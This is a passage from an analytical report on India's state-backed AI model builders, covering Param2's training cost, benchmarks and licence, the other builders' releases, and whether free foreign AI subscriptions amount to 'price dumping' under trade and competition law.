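The card gives "total GPU hours" as 576, but that is only 24 days expressed in hours. Its estimate of the electricity used reveals the number of GPUs. BharatGen based the estimate on the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100, and added 25% for the data centre:

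258,048 kWh ÷ (0.7 kW × 1.25 × 576 hours) = 512 GPUs.

That makes about 295,000 GPU-hours. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a total of 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Each GPU would have averaged about 300 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an H100. Param2 therefore took more computing to train than Sarvam's 30B model, but less than half as much as its 105B model.

The run would have cost ₹4.1 crore at ₹139 an hour, the mission's early price for a six-month reservation. That is less than half a per cent of BharatGen's grant, though the estimate leaves out trial runs, data and salaries. But the grant was for models of up to a trillion parameters, and BharatGen's largest public model by November 2026 was 59 times smaller than that.

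In a press release published by Analytics Insight as *BharatGen Unveils 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* (2026), BharatGen calls Param2 sovereign and says it built its training pipeline on Nvidia's commercial software suite. The two claims are consistent if "sovereign" refers to the weights, which BharatGen can run for as long as it has suitable machines. To train a successor, however, BharatGen would need either Nvidia's chips and tools or a lot of time to move to others.

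### How well Param2 performs

BharatGen tested Param2 against Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. The table includes eight of the 20 tests.

| Test | Param2 | Qwen1.5-MoE | R1-Distill 14B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.8 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 46.6 | 66.4 |
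| MMLU in Hindi | 59.2 | 33.3 | 44.5 | 24.3 | 50.3 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 44.0 | 53.8 | 45.3 | 49.0 |
| ARC Challenge in ten Indian languages | 36.4 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 57.3 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 36.6 | 33.5 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| IFEval (obeying precise instructions) | 34.1 | 13.2 | 51.8 | 12.8 | 31.4 |
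| Sanskriti (Indian culture) | 66.5 | 28.7 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 75.1 |

Param2 came first on 11 of the 20 tests, including five of the six on Indian languages and culture. It beat DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has nearly the same design, on all 20. Among the Indian tests, it lost only Sanskriti, the one that comes closest to measuring the "Indianness" that Bal wants. OpenAI's model and the R1 offshoot both scored about eight points higher on that test.

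Param2's lead in Indian languages is smaller than it looks. Most ARC questions have four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%, and three of the four rivals did no better. Param2 scored 36.4, only 11 points above guessing and 20 points below its score in English.

Param2 scored a point higher on MMLU in Hindi than in English, although half of its training text was English. The four foreign models each lost between 16 and 29 points in Hindi. Param2's result may be due to BharatGen using different questions or instructions for the two languages, or to translated copies of the questions being in the training data. The ARC results look more plausible and are a better guide.

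BharatGen ran all the tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. This makes the comparison simpler but puts models built to reason at a disadvantage. A score of 36.5 on school arithmetic is a poor measure of gpt-oss-20b, which normally works through a problem before answering. The tests also didn't cover Param2's own reasoning, even though BharatGen refers to it in the model's name. Two of the rivals dated from 2024, and BharatGen left out the newer Qwen and Gemma models that an Indian developer would have considered in early 2026. It also used none of the tests in Sarvam's main comparison, so readers can't directly compare Param2 with Sarvam's 30B.

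Bal had told Anzar and Shivam that Param2 was in the same range as other models with 17 to 20 billion parameters, and that BharatGen would publish its results so that people could judge. The published results support his claim if Param2 is compared with models that are a year or two old. In the model card, BharatGen describes Param2 as an early version with no safety training and warns that it isn't ready for public services without more work.

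### A public model that businesses may not use

BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), the model's entry on the government's AIKosh site, lists a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use, and the model card mentions BharatGen's own non-commercial licence. A start-up therefore needs BharatGen's permission to sell a product built on Param2.

Sarvam, a private company, lets anyone sell products based on its models, as does OpenAI with gpt-oss-20b. An Indian entrepreneur therefore has fewer rights to use BharatGen's taxpayer-funded model than OpenAI's. This is also hard to reconcile with the DST launch statement, which promised BharatGen's models "as a public good" and said they would let start-ups build applications quickly and affordably.

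IIT Bombay says BharatGen chose these terms because it wants to earn licence fees from companies and rely less on grants. This is a fair aim, but BharatGen could charge only companies above a certain size and let smaller ones use the model for free. Under the present terms, it loses users among the start-ups the mission was meant to help, which have free alternatives.

Param2 had 94 downloads on AIKosh, but BharatGen's Hugging Face page showed 37,600 by the middle of 2026, compared with 2,283 a month in the spring. Automated systems can inflate download counts, so these figures do not measure how many people use the model. In 2026 BharatGen appointed eight advisers from finance, technology, policy and defence as it prepared Param2 for wider use. Kanchwala notes in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that the advisers have no decision-making power.

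BharatGen's smaller models may be more useful than Param2. They include speech recognition and text-to-speech models that each cover 12 languages, and versions of Param-1 for farming, finance, law and Ayurvedic medicine. On 26 November 2026, BharatGen announced Patram 1.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that reads scanned forms, handwriting and stamped certificates. It takes in the whole page as an image and marks the fields it can't read instead of guessing, according to *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* (Faisal, 2026). Indian banks and government offices have many such documents, and a wrong account number does more harm than a missing one.

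### What the other builders have released

The table covers the other builders' models as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Builder | Model | Task | Size | Results at launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnani | Speech-to-speech model | Spoken conversation with customers | 14B, with 32B planned | None | In development |
| Gnani | Vachana | Text-to-speech and voice cloning in 12 languages | Not given | None | Shown in February |
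| Avataar | Varya | Video generation | Not given | None | Released |
| Soket | EKA-1 | Mathematics, code, reasoning and use of tools | Not given | None | Released in November |
| ZenteiQ | Dhīr | Answering questions from documents, offline | 2B and 5B | None | Released in November |
| Chariot | Chariot-1 language model | General text | 10.7B, 1.7B and 0.745B | Training speed and token counts | Launched 26 November |
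| Chariot | Chariot-1 text-to-speech | Speech in English and ten Indian languages | Not given | Pronunciation test | Launched 26 November |

Most speech systems turn a caller's words into text, write a reply, then read it out. Gnani's speech-to-speech model is meant to go straight from sound to sound, which can save time and preserve the tone of voice. Puri reports that Gnani is building it on Nvidia's speech models, and that adapting one of those to Indian languages made it 15 times cheaper to run. He writes that this lets Gnani handle more than 10 million calls a day. These claims come from a supplier praising its customer, but the saving is a good argument for adapting foreign models. Vachana is a separate product, which Gnani showed at the summit, according to Vision IAS's *India unveiled three Sovereign AI models at the AI Impact Summit* (2026).

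Soket and ZenteiQ released their models together in early November, as IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported. Soket's EKA-1 covers all 22 scheduled languages and English. Soket describes it as open and "sparse", which normally means a mixture of experts. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, said it was tailored to banking, financial services and cybersecurity, whereas the 2025 plan was for a model with 120 billion parameters for defence, healthcare and education. IANS gives no size or scores, so the announcement doesn't show whether EKA-1 has the planned number of parameters.

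ZenteiQ's project changed more. In 2025 the company was to build models of 8 to 80 billion parameters for engineering and scientific computing. Its Dhīr model has 2 or 5 billion parameters, runs on a phone without a connection, and answers questions from documents. An army post or a rural clinic may well need such a tool more than another large model. But Google, Alibaba and others give away models of this size, and ZenteiQ has yet to show that Dhīr is better.

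### Chariot-1, and where Gan AI went

Chariot published more about its methods than the other three did, describing three ideas for cheaper training. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) gives most of the details.

IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so that what a model learns from Hindi can help it with Bengali. Most Indian scripts have a common ancestor and similar letters, but computers store each script separately. The word for king is *raja* in both Hindi and Bengali, for example, but a model receives two unrelated strings. Chariot reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and results in Indian languages that are 5% to 8% better for the same amount of computing. The second gain is more interesting because many developers have built efficient tokenizers,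 but few have found a way to get more out of scarce text. Chariot has released IndicShift as open source, so others can check these results.

Nested Training produces all three sizes of the language model in one run, which Chariot says is 62% faster than training them separately. A language model normally scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Chariot instead divides the vocabulary into 11 groups and scores only the relevant group. Faisal (2026) reports in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* that this speeds up training by 38% and that the largest model activates 4 billion parameters per token.

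These results concern how cheaply Chariot trained its language model, but neither IANS nor Faisal reports how well it answers questions. The evidence for Chariot's speech models is better. Its text-to-speech model read out more than 97% of difficult items correctly in a test with 2,251 pieces of non-standard text. In October, its speech-recognition model made fewer errors than every rival Chariot tested in the ten most spoken Indian languages, according to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026). The model transcribes while the person is still talking, whereas some rivals had the whole recording first. This comparison comes from a company press release, but if outsiders confirm it, it would be among the mission's best results.

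IANS reports that Chariot was among the first four teams selected, though its name is not on the February list of 12 builders. Those four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. The first three still work under their own names, so Chariot must have taken Gan AI's place. Suvrat Bhooshan, one of Chariot's two founders, also founded Gan AI. Chariot dates only from 2026, according to Faisal. MeitY should explain how a project it awarded to Gan AI in May 2025 came to belong to Chariot, and on what terms. The product has also changed, from a 70-billion-parameter speech model to a set of much smaller ones.

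### Twelve builders, twenty models

In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones (NewKerala.com, *India Identifies 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). The 12 large models may not match the 12 builders, and the eight small ones may not all come from new teams, because two of the builders were planning models that would not normally be called large. GenLoop's were to have 2 billion parameters and Shodh AI's 7 billion.

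Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) gives a simpler answer, that the 12 builders are developing all 20 models. Sarvam and ZenteiQ have each released two sizes, GenLoop planned three models, and BharatGen has published many more. This is the most likely reading, but it isn't certain because Vaishnaw named models from only four builders.

On 9 November Business Standard listed Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI as still working towards a release, which an official expected over the next 12 to 15 months. Gan AI launched Chariot 17 days later. GenLoop and Intellihealth appear neither on that list nor among the builders with finished models. Counting them, six builders have no release under the mission, or five if Gnani's Vachana counts.

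The new deadline is February 2028, 29 months after selection for the builders chosen in September 2025. Vaishnaw had promised several models within ten months of the original call. Tech Mahindra's delay is hard to understand, because Puri wrote in February that it had already developed its 8-billion-parameter model for classrooms, using Nvidia's Nemotron. Nine months later, the company had still not released it.

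### "Up to 80 per cent" of the frontier

An official told Business Standard that some Indian models already had "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of the world's best. The official did not name the models or the test. The claim matters because the government was considering whether to tell critical departments to avoid foreign models completely.

The best outside measure does not support it. Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam's 105B 18 points in April, when its index had started the year with GPT-5.2 in the lead on 51:

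18 ÷ 51 ≈ 35%.

Eighty per cent of 51 is about 41, and the world's best open-weight model had only just passed that, with 42. Sarvam's November upgrade is clearly better than the model the firm tested, but the leading models have improved too.

Whether a model reaches 80% of the best models' performance depends on the test. The 105B scored 81.7 on MMLU Pro, which is at least 81.7% of the best model's score, since the maximum is 100. On a test of repairing real software it scored 45, or 56% of the roughly 80 that leading models had reached by the end of 2025. Param2's 57.8 on MMLU is about two-thirds of the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023, although GPT-4 was given five sample questions first.

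The ratio of two scores also hides how much the difference matters. Suppose a leading model gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and an Indian model 76%, or four-fifths as often. If the job has ten steps and all must be right, the leading model finishes it 60% of the time and the Indian model 6%.

If Chariot's results hold up, 80% is too low a figure for transcribing spoken Tamil or Odia, and a ministry setting up a telephone helpline would have good reason to try an Indian model first. But there is no evidence for anything close to 80% on writing and repairing software, which a defence laboratory might want an AI agent to do.

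## Is cheap foreign AI "price dumping"?

At the February 2026 summit, BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, accused foreign companies of "price dumping" AI into India. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI, Google and the American AI search company Perplexity had begun offering Indians long free subscriptions. These large offers made it harder for any Indian company to sell a chatbot to the public. But trade law defines dumping only for goods, and a complaint under India's competition law would probably fail too. The case for helping Indian developers therefore has to rest on other grounds, which support public purchases and subsidies more than a ban.

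### Bal's and Raghavan's case

Bal made the accusation in an interview reported in *'Price dumping of AI into India'* (Padmanabhan, 2026). He said India would ban the imports if a foreign company in any other industry gave away a product that "may cost a trillion dollars to make". He also complained that Indians' conversations with ChatGPT improve a model that Indians then buy back, which he compared to "exporting cotton and importing textile". Under British rule, India sent raw cotton to English mills and bought the finished cloth.

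Bal conceded that cheap AI raises productivity and economic growth in the short term, and called the subject "a hard conversation". He still wanted the dumping to stop but did not say how.

Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam made a similar case to Business Today. He said a start-up could hardly compete for consumers when the best models were free, and asked for "some policy response". He proposed that central and state governments become the "buyer of first resort" for Indian models. He warned that without sovereignty, India would become a "digital colony".

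Together, their argument has five steps:

1. Foreign companies sell AI in India for less than it costs them.
2. This stops Indian rivals from winning customers and growing.
3. Indian users' data improves the foreign products.
4. India comes to depend on foreign suppliers.
5. The state should therefore intervene.

Some of these steps could be true without the others. For example, India might depend on foreign AI because it is better, in which case higher prices would not help. Both men also have an interest in the outcome, since Sarvam sells models and BharatGen hopes to earn licence fees from companies.

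### What the foreign companies gave away

Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator, announced the first big offer in July 2025 (Airtel, 2025). Google's offer followed in October, and OpenAI's opened five days later. *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (Reliance Industries, 2025) sets out the terms of Google's offer.

| Plan | Opened | Free period | Who could claim it | Stated value |
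|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro, through Airtel | 17 July 2025 | 12 months | All 360 million Airtel customers | ₹17,000 |
| Google AI Pro, through Jio | 30 October 2025 | 18 months | Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans, at first only those aged 18 to 25 | ₹35,100 |
| ChatGPT Go | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | Users in India who entered a payment method | ₹4,788 (₹399 a month) |

Reliance, which owns Jio, promised to extend Google's offer to every Jio customer, but *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025) limited it to customers on unlimited 5G plans. A week later Jio dropped the offer's age limit, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Reliance Jio Expands Free Google AI Pro Access*. The plan came with Google's best model at the time and two terabytes of storage. *Students in India Just Got a Gemini Upgrade* describes Google's separate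 free plan for students.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 as its cheapest paid plan. The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025) explains that anyone who claimed the free year had to enter a card or an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. After 12 months, OpenAI would charge ₹399 a month unless the user cancelled.

In January 2026, Perplexity began asking for payment details under new global billing rules. This angered customers who had signed up for a free year without them, Padmanabhan reported in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file* (2026). Airtel closed the offer to new users that month. The original terms had set 16 January as the end date, Ayushi Singh notes in *Airtel wraps up Perplexity Pro deal, rolls out new benefit*.

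### How many people took the offers

Perplexity's results are the best documented. *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, gives 56 million downloads in India during the seven-month promotion. Perplexity's monthly active users rose from a peak of about 2.6 million before the promotion to 22 million, which was still only 6% of the customers Airtel had offered the plan to. In July 2026, six months after the offer closed to new users, 14 million people were still using the app each month.

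Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimates that Perplexity's revenue from Indian app users rose by about 60% after the promotion ended. The data does not separate customers who chose to pay from those who forgot to cancel.

ChatGPT was already popular in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its weekly users there at 100 million, second only to the United States, according to Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026). That figure covers all ChatGPT users, so it doesn't show how many claimed the free year of Go.

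India accounted for about 20% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but only about 1% of the spending in them, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) uses another set of Sensor Tower figures and puts the share of downloads at 16%. The free year cost OpenAI some sales at first. ChatGPT's Indian app revenue fell by 33% in November 2025 and 32% in December. But *India Mobile App Market in Q1 2026* (Chen, 2026) ranks ChatGPT among India's top three apps by revenue in the following quarter.

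These offers show that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were willing to give up income for a year or more to gain market share. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described OpenAI's offer as a bid to capture a market of 1.4 billion people. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* adds that the companies want data on how Indians use AI, which they can later turn into revenue.

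These offers do not show that foreign AI is free in general. ChatGPT Go doesn't include the API, which start-ups use to build OpenAI's models into their own products and which OpenAI bills separately. Anthropic, which made no comparable nationwide offer, said in February 2026 that India was its second-largest market and that its annualised revenue there had doubled since October.

### What trade law calls dumping

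The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a precise definition. A company dumps a product when its export price is below the product's "normal value", which is usually the price in the company's home market. The dumping margin is

normal value − export price,

which investigators express as a percentage of the export price. If the company sells too little at home, or sells there at a loss for a long time, they can use the cost of production plus reasonable overheads and profit instead.

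Before a government can act against low-priced imports, investigators must also find that the dumped imports have caused or threaten "material injury" to a domestic industry, or have materially slowed its establishment. The government may then charge a duty no higher than the dumping margin. This duty is the normal remedy, not the import ban that Bal mentioned, and the rules do not require countries to stop dumping.

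Under the home-price test, ChatGPT Go looks different from the other two offers. Google AI Pro cost about $20 a month in the United States, and Reliance's quoted price of ₹35,100 for 18 months is nearly the same, at ₹1,950 a month. Perplexity's Indian and American prices also roughly matched. Any dumping in those two offers therefore lay in the free period, not the normal price. ChatGPT Go is cheaper in India even at full price. OpenAI charged $8 a month when it launched the plan in the United States in January 2026, while the Indian price of ₹399 a month is about $4.20. That implies a dumping margin of around 90% before adjusting for tax.

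The free period is harder to assess because Indian phone companies distributed two of the plans. Jio may pay Google for each subscription that its customers get free. If so, that payment is the relevant export price, but the Reliance announcement does not include a figure.

This is all hypothetical, because the WTO's anti-dumping agreement applies to goods, and its separate agreement on services has no anti-dumping rules. India's own law, section 9A of the Customs Tariff Act, also applies anti-dumping duties to an imported "article". WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software counts as a good, but a chatbot that runs on a server abroad is clearly closer to a service. Bal is using "dumping" in its everyday sense, and Indian trade officials have no duty they could charge in response.

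If anti-dumping rules did cover services, Indian developers could argue injury, which includes slowing the creation of a new industry. They would still have to show that low prices caused the injury. In April 2026, Sarvam's larger model scored little more than half as high as a free OpenAI model of similar size on an independent index, so weak sales could as easily have been due to quality.

### The cost of one more answer

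Whether a company sells below cost depends on which costs one counts. Bal's "trillion dollars" is far more than anyone has spent to train a single model, and closer to what the whole industry is investing in chips and data centres. Raghavan spoke of "billions or hundreds of billions". Both were describing money that a company spends before it has any customers, and this amount does not rise with each additional query from India.

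Suppose a company spends ₹10,000 crore, a little over $1 billion, to train a model. It uses the model for a year and has 50 crore (500 million) users worldwide, who each ask 300 questions a month. A typical question, with the earlier conversation, comes to 2,000 input tokens, and the answer to 400 output tokens. As a stand-in for the cost of running the model, take Sarvam's November 2026 prices of ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. One more answer then costs

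(2,000 × ₹10 + 400 × ₹25) ÷ 1,000,000 = ₹0.03,

or ₹9 per user each month. Each user's share of the training cost is

₹10,000 crore ÷ 50 crore users ÷ 12 months ≈ ₹17 a month.

The full cost is therefore about ₹26 a month. A free plan with no other income loses money whether or not training is counted. If advertisements bring in ₹15 per user, the company covers the cost of answering but not the cost of training as well. At ₹399 a month, the company earns 15 times the full cost.

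Real costs vary a lot. A leading model costs several times more per token than Sarvam's, and someone who generates videos or has the model reason for minutes at a time uses far more computing power. But even if each answer cost ten times as much, a user who paid ₹399 would still be profitable. On these assumptions, the normal Indian price covers the cost of serving a user, and only the free year is below cost.

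The example also shows why a company would charge Indians less than Americans. Serving one more user costs ₹9, so any price above that helps pay for training. Film and software companies have long charged less in poorer countries for the same reason. Indian customers gain from the lower price, and a company can offer it indefinitely without driving anyone out of business.

OpenAI is starting to earn money even from its free tier in India. In August 2026 it announced that it would show advertisements to Indian users of its Free and Go plans. IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026) reports the announcement and links it to OpenAI's planned share listing. Punjabi Jagran (2026), a Punjabi-language newspaper, puts foreign companies' AI earnings in India at ₹1,000 crore from 10 crore users. That is ₹100 per user, about a quarter of the price of one month of ChatGPT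 Go.

### Predatory pricing under the Competition Act

India's competition law does cover services. Section 4 of the Competition Act, 2002 prohibits a dominant company from charging a predatory price, defined as one set below cost "with a view to reduce competition or eliminate the competitors". A complaint must therefore show that the company is dominant, that its price is below cost, and that it set the price for that purpose.

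The Competition Commission of India normally measures cost as average variable cost, which is the costs that rise with output divided by the number of units. In the example, that includes the ₹9 for answers but not the ₹17 for training. The commission can choose a broader measure that includes investment in the product, and that choice could decide an AI case. A free year with no advertising would be below cost even on the narrower measure.

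Proving dominance is the bigger obstacle. The act sets no threshold, and the commission looks at market share, resources, barriers to entry and how much customers depend on the company. OpenAI has more than 60% of India's app revenue from generative AI, according to The Hans India, which is a reasonable start for a complaint. But that figure leaves out sales to businesses, and OpenAI has to give its product away for a year because Google and Perplexity are doing the same, which suggests it faces competitive pressure. Perplexity, with at most 22 million users, is far from dominant.

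When Jio entered the mobile market in 2016 with free calls and data, Airtel complained to the commission of predatory pricing. The commission dismissed the complaint in 2017 because Jio, with under 7% of the market, was not dominant, and it saw nothing wrong with a newcomer using low prices to win customers. By 2025, when Jio and Airtel were both giving away foreign AI, Jio had become India's largest mobile operator and several of its rivals had closed or merged. Someone who shares Bal's fears could fairly cite this as a case where the law came too late.

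Predatory pricing also pays only if the company can raise its prices once its rivals have gone. So far OpenAI has returned to the ₹399 it charged before the promotion, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). It has even offered a discount to some people who try to leave, which a monopolist would not need to do. They can get three months at ₹99 a month, and the offer may appear after they give price as their reason and name Google's Gemini as the alternative, according to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*.

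A complaint against Google might be more likely to succeed if it concerned bundling. In 2022 the commission found that Google had abused a dominant position in the market for Android phones. A company that uses dominance in one market to enter another can break the same section of the act, whatever its costs are. The complainant would have to show that Google used Android to push Gemini, and the Jio offer alone is not enough to show this.

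### Which Indian companies lose sales

The damage is clearest in consumer chatbots. Few people would pay for Sarvam's chatbot, Indus, while ChatGPT and Gemini are free. Sarvam also loses users who would have shown it what to fix, and Raghavan worries that without large-scale use, Indian models will not improve fast enough to stay competitive.

Most of Sarvam's customers are businesses, though, and in that market Sarvam is the cheap supplier. Its low price is introductory, the same tactic OpenAI is using on a larger scale. Neither company is doing anything improper, since new sellers often accept a loss while customers try the product.

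Bal's grounds for objecting to dumping apply to BharatGen as well. He told Anzar and Shivam that BharatGen was entirely government-funded and had begun with ₹235 crore from the Department of Science and Technology. In an earlier Outlook Business interview, *Indian AI Models Critical for Strategic, Cultural Reasons*, he said its open models would remain freely available, while companies would pay for support and customised versions. A developer in Nepal or Bangladesh could describe that as a foreign state spending a fortune on a product and giving it to its neighbours.

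Start-ups that build applications are on the other side of the argument because they build on cheap models, and they far outnumber model builders. Workers gain too. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Not all of that use depends on free plans, and frequent use doesn't necessarily mean higher output, but Bal was right to concede the short-term benefit. For every crore of people who claimed the free year of ChatGPT Go, OpenAI gave away subscriptions with a list price of ₹4,788 crore, more than the mission's five-year budget for computing. The value to users is smaller, since most would not have paid.

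The free open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and OpenAI have a dumping margin of zero, because their home price and export price are both zero. They also don't pass through customs. For a company like Sarvam, they are tougher competition than a free ChatGPT subscription because they serve the same business customers and can run on the same kind of GPU.

Chinese developers also sell access very cheaply. China Money Network's *China’s Low-Cost AI Push Challenges India’s Dependence on Foreign Models* (2026) summarises a report by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed well enough for large companies at a fraction of the price of Anthropic's models. If India forced American companies to charge more, many businesses would switch to a Chinese model, and Indian developers might gain very little.

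### Cotton, cloth and conversations

Bal's cotton comparison is partly right. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the company may use conversations to improve its models, and users can opt out at any time. Few people change such settings, so most Indian conversations are probably available for training. In return, users get a free or cheap service but no share in the improved product.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, a mill uses up the cotton it spins, but a conversation can train any number of models, so Indian companies could train on the same text if users agreed. Second, since 2023 OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API by default, so when an Indian start-up builds a product on GPT models, its customers' conversations stay out of training unless it opts in. The "exports" therefore come mainly from people who use OpenAI's own chatbot.

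The data's value depends on the language. Another million English conversations from Bengaluru add little to what OpenAI already has. Conversations in Maithili, or in Hindi typed in Latin letters, are much scarcer, and they show how people write and what they ask about. BharatGen has to find such material source by source, while OpenAI receives it every day. On this point, Bal's complaint is stronger than the word "dumping" suggests.

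But OpenAI would collect the same data from each user if it charged ₹399, though it would have fewer users. A better remedy would be to make training on conversations opt-in, or to pay Indians to contribute conversations to a public collection. India's 2023 data protection act requires consent for many uses of personal data, but its main obligations do not take effect until 2027.

### Protecting an infant industry

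An old economic argument fits Bal's and Raghavan's concerns better than dumping does. A new industry may have high costs only because it is new. Its workers learn by producing, and its costs fall as it grows. If established foreign companies take all the customers first, the new industry never grows enough to lower its costs. Temporary protection could then create an industry that later survives without help.

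Economists usually attach two conditions to protecting an industry. The industry must eventually manage without protection (John Stuart Mill's condition), and the later gains must exceed the cost of protecting it in the meantime (Charles Bastable's). Whether an industry meets them depends heavily on how long it needs protection.

Suppose protection costs the country ₹1,000 crore a year for five years, after which the industry needs no help and brings a permanent gain of ₹500 crore a year. Discounted at 8% a year, the cost is worth ₹3,993 crore today and the gain ₹4,254 crore, for a net gain of ₹261 crore. If the industry takes ten years to mature, the cost rises to ₹6,710 crore and the gain falls to ₹2,895 crore, for a net loss of ₹3,815 crore. This timing matters for the mission because several of its builders are already late.

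Some good evidence supports the argument. Napoleon's blockade of British trade kept British yarn out of some parts of France more than others. The economist Réka Juhász found that mechanised cotton spinning grew faster in the better protected regions, and that the advantage lasted after the wars. South Korea is the usual modern example. From the 1960s its government gave companies cheap credit and protected them at home, but tied much of the support to exports, so they also had to satisfy foreign customers.

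The failures of protectionism are at least as well known, and some of them happened in India. For decades its government kept foreign cars out, and customers waited years for the Ambassador, which was based on a 1950s British design and changed little. Until the early 1990s, Brazil reserved its small-computer market for local companies. A computer industry developed, but Brazilian businesses paid far more for older machines, and most of the manufacturers struggled once imports were allowed. In both countries, the protected companies had no deadline for becoming competitive and no pressure to win customers abroad.

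As in the Brazilian case, the main users of AI are other companies, so a worse or more expensive model would hold back banks, hospitals and India's huge software industry. The technology also moves so fast that an Indian developer would have to improve faster than OpenAI and Google just to stop falling further behind.

If Indian models will one day be profitable, investors could cover the early losses, as they have for OpenAI. The best argument for the state paying instead is that the developer doesn't keep all the benefits. Engineers who learn to train models at Sarvam can leave and start other companies, and the country gains some security against being cut off from foreign AI. These benefits are a good reason to pay for training engineers and building models, but a poor one for making ChatGPT more expensive.

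In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that India has selected a few companies for support without building the industry around them, and that this explains commercial choices such as Sarvam's decision to offer Chinese models. The investment firm Bernstein, whose report China Money Network also summarises, recommends building models for particular fields such as health care and finance, where Indian companies hold data that foreign ones lack. Both approaches would leave foreign general-purpose models on sale.

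### Bans, price floors, purchases and subsidies

India could enforce a ban on foreign chatbots fairly well. In June 2020 it blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on national security grounds, and most people stopped using them. But a ban on ChatGPT would take away a tool that 100 million Indians use every week, with no Indian product of similar quality to replace it. It would not affect open-weight models already on Indian machines. The United States could also retaliate against India's software exports, which are worth far more than the AI subscriptions.

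If India set a price floor by requiring every company to charge at least ₹399 a month, users would pay more and most of the extra money would go to OpenAI and Google. Sarvam would also have to charge that much unless the government openly exempted Indian companies. A tax on foreign AI companies' revenue would at least bring the money to the treasury. India had a 6% levy on foreign companies' online advertising income, but abolished it in April 2025, 16 months before OpenAI announced its Indian advertisements.

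Raghavan's proposal is more promising. A ministry that buys an Indian model gives the developer income, users and evidence of what goes wrong, and nobody else has to pay more for AI. India has not joined the WTO's agreement on government procurement, and it already favours local suppliers in many public contracts.

The income might disappoint him, however. Suppose a government helpline used Sarvam's model to answer ten questions a month for each of 10 crore people. At ₹0.03 an answer, the annual bill would be

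10 crore × 10 × 12 × ₹0.03 = ₹36 crore.

Sarvam's GPUs cost ₹246.71 crore for six months, before the subsidy. At current prices, revenue from even a vast public service would cover less than 15% of that. Governments would have to buy complete services, with speech, software and support, or pay well above the market price to make "companies like us able to pay the bills", as Raghavan put it. Paying above the market price is a subsidy, and it is harder to see in a ministry's purchasing budget than in the mission's accounts.

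A supplier also has little reason to improve its product when its customers can't go elsewhere. The purchases would be safer if ministries tested several models on their own tasks in languages such as Marathi or Odia, published the scores, and repeated the competition every year. Ministries could test foreign models too, even when only an Indian model could win the contract, so that taxpayers could see what they gave up by favoring Indian models.

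Open subsidies have the advantage that everyone can see their cost and Parliament can end them. In the earlier Outlook Business interview, Bal favoured incentives for start-ups that use Indian models and keep their data in India, and said that Indian models would have to match foreign ones on quality and cost. These incentives were a milder and better proposal than the import ban he mentioned a few months later. The mission mostly subsidises training. A subsidy for running Indian models would address Raghavan's complaint more directly, because start-ups would receive it only if they used an Indian model.

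Yadav argues that India should instead use the size of its market, which he says no large AI company can do without, to secure access to foreign models before it tries to copy them. India could also bargain for data, for example by making foreign companies share anonymised conversations in Indian languages. But this would not produce an Indian developer that could take over if the bargain broke down.

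### The official response

By early December 2026 the government had announced no ban, price floor or competition case against the free plans. Acting against them would have been awkward, because the ministers who fund Indian models also want Indians to use AI widely, and Jio and Airtel, which distributed two of the three plans, are among the country's largest companies. Jio also supplies GPUs to the mission.

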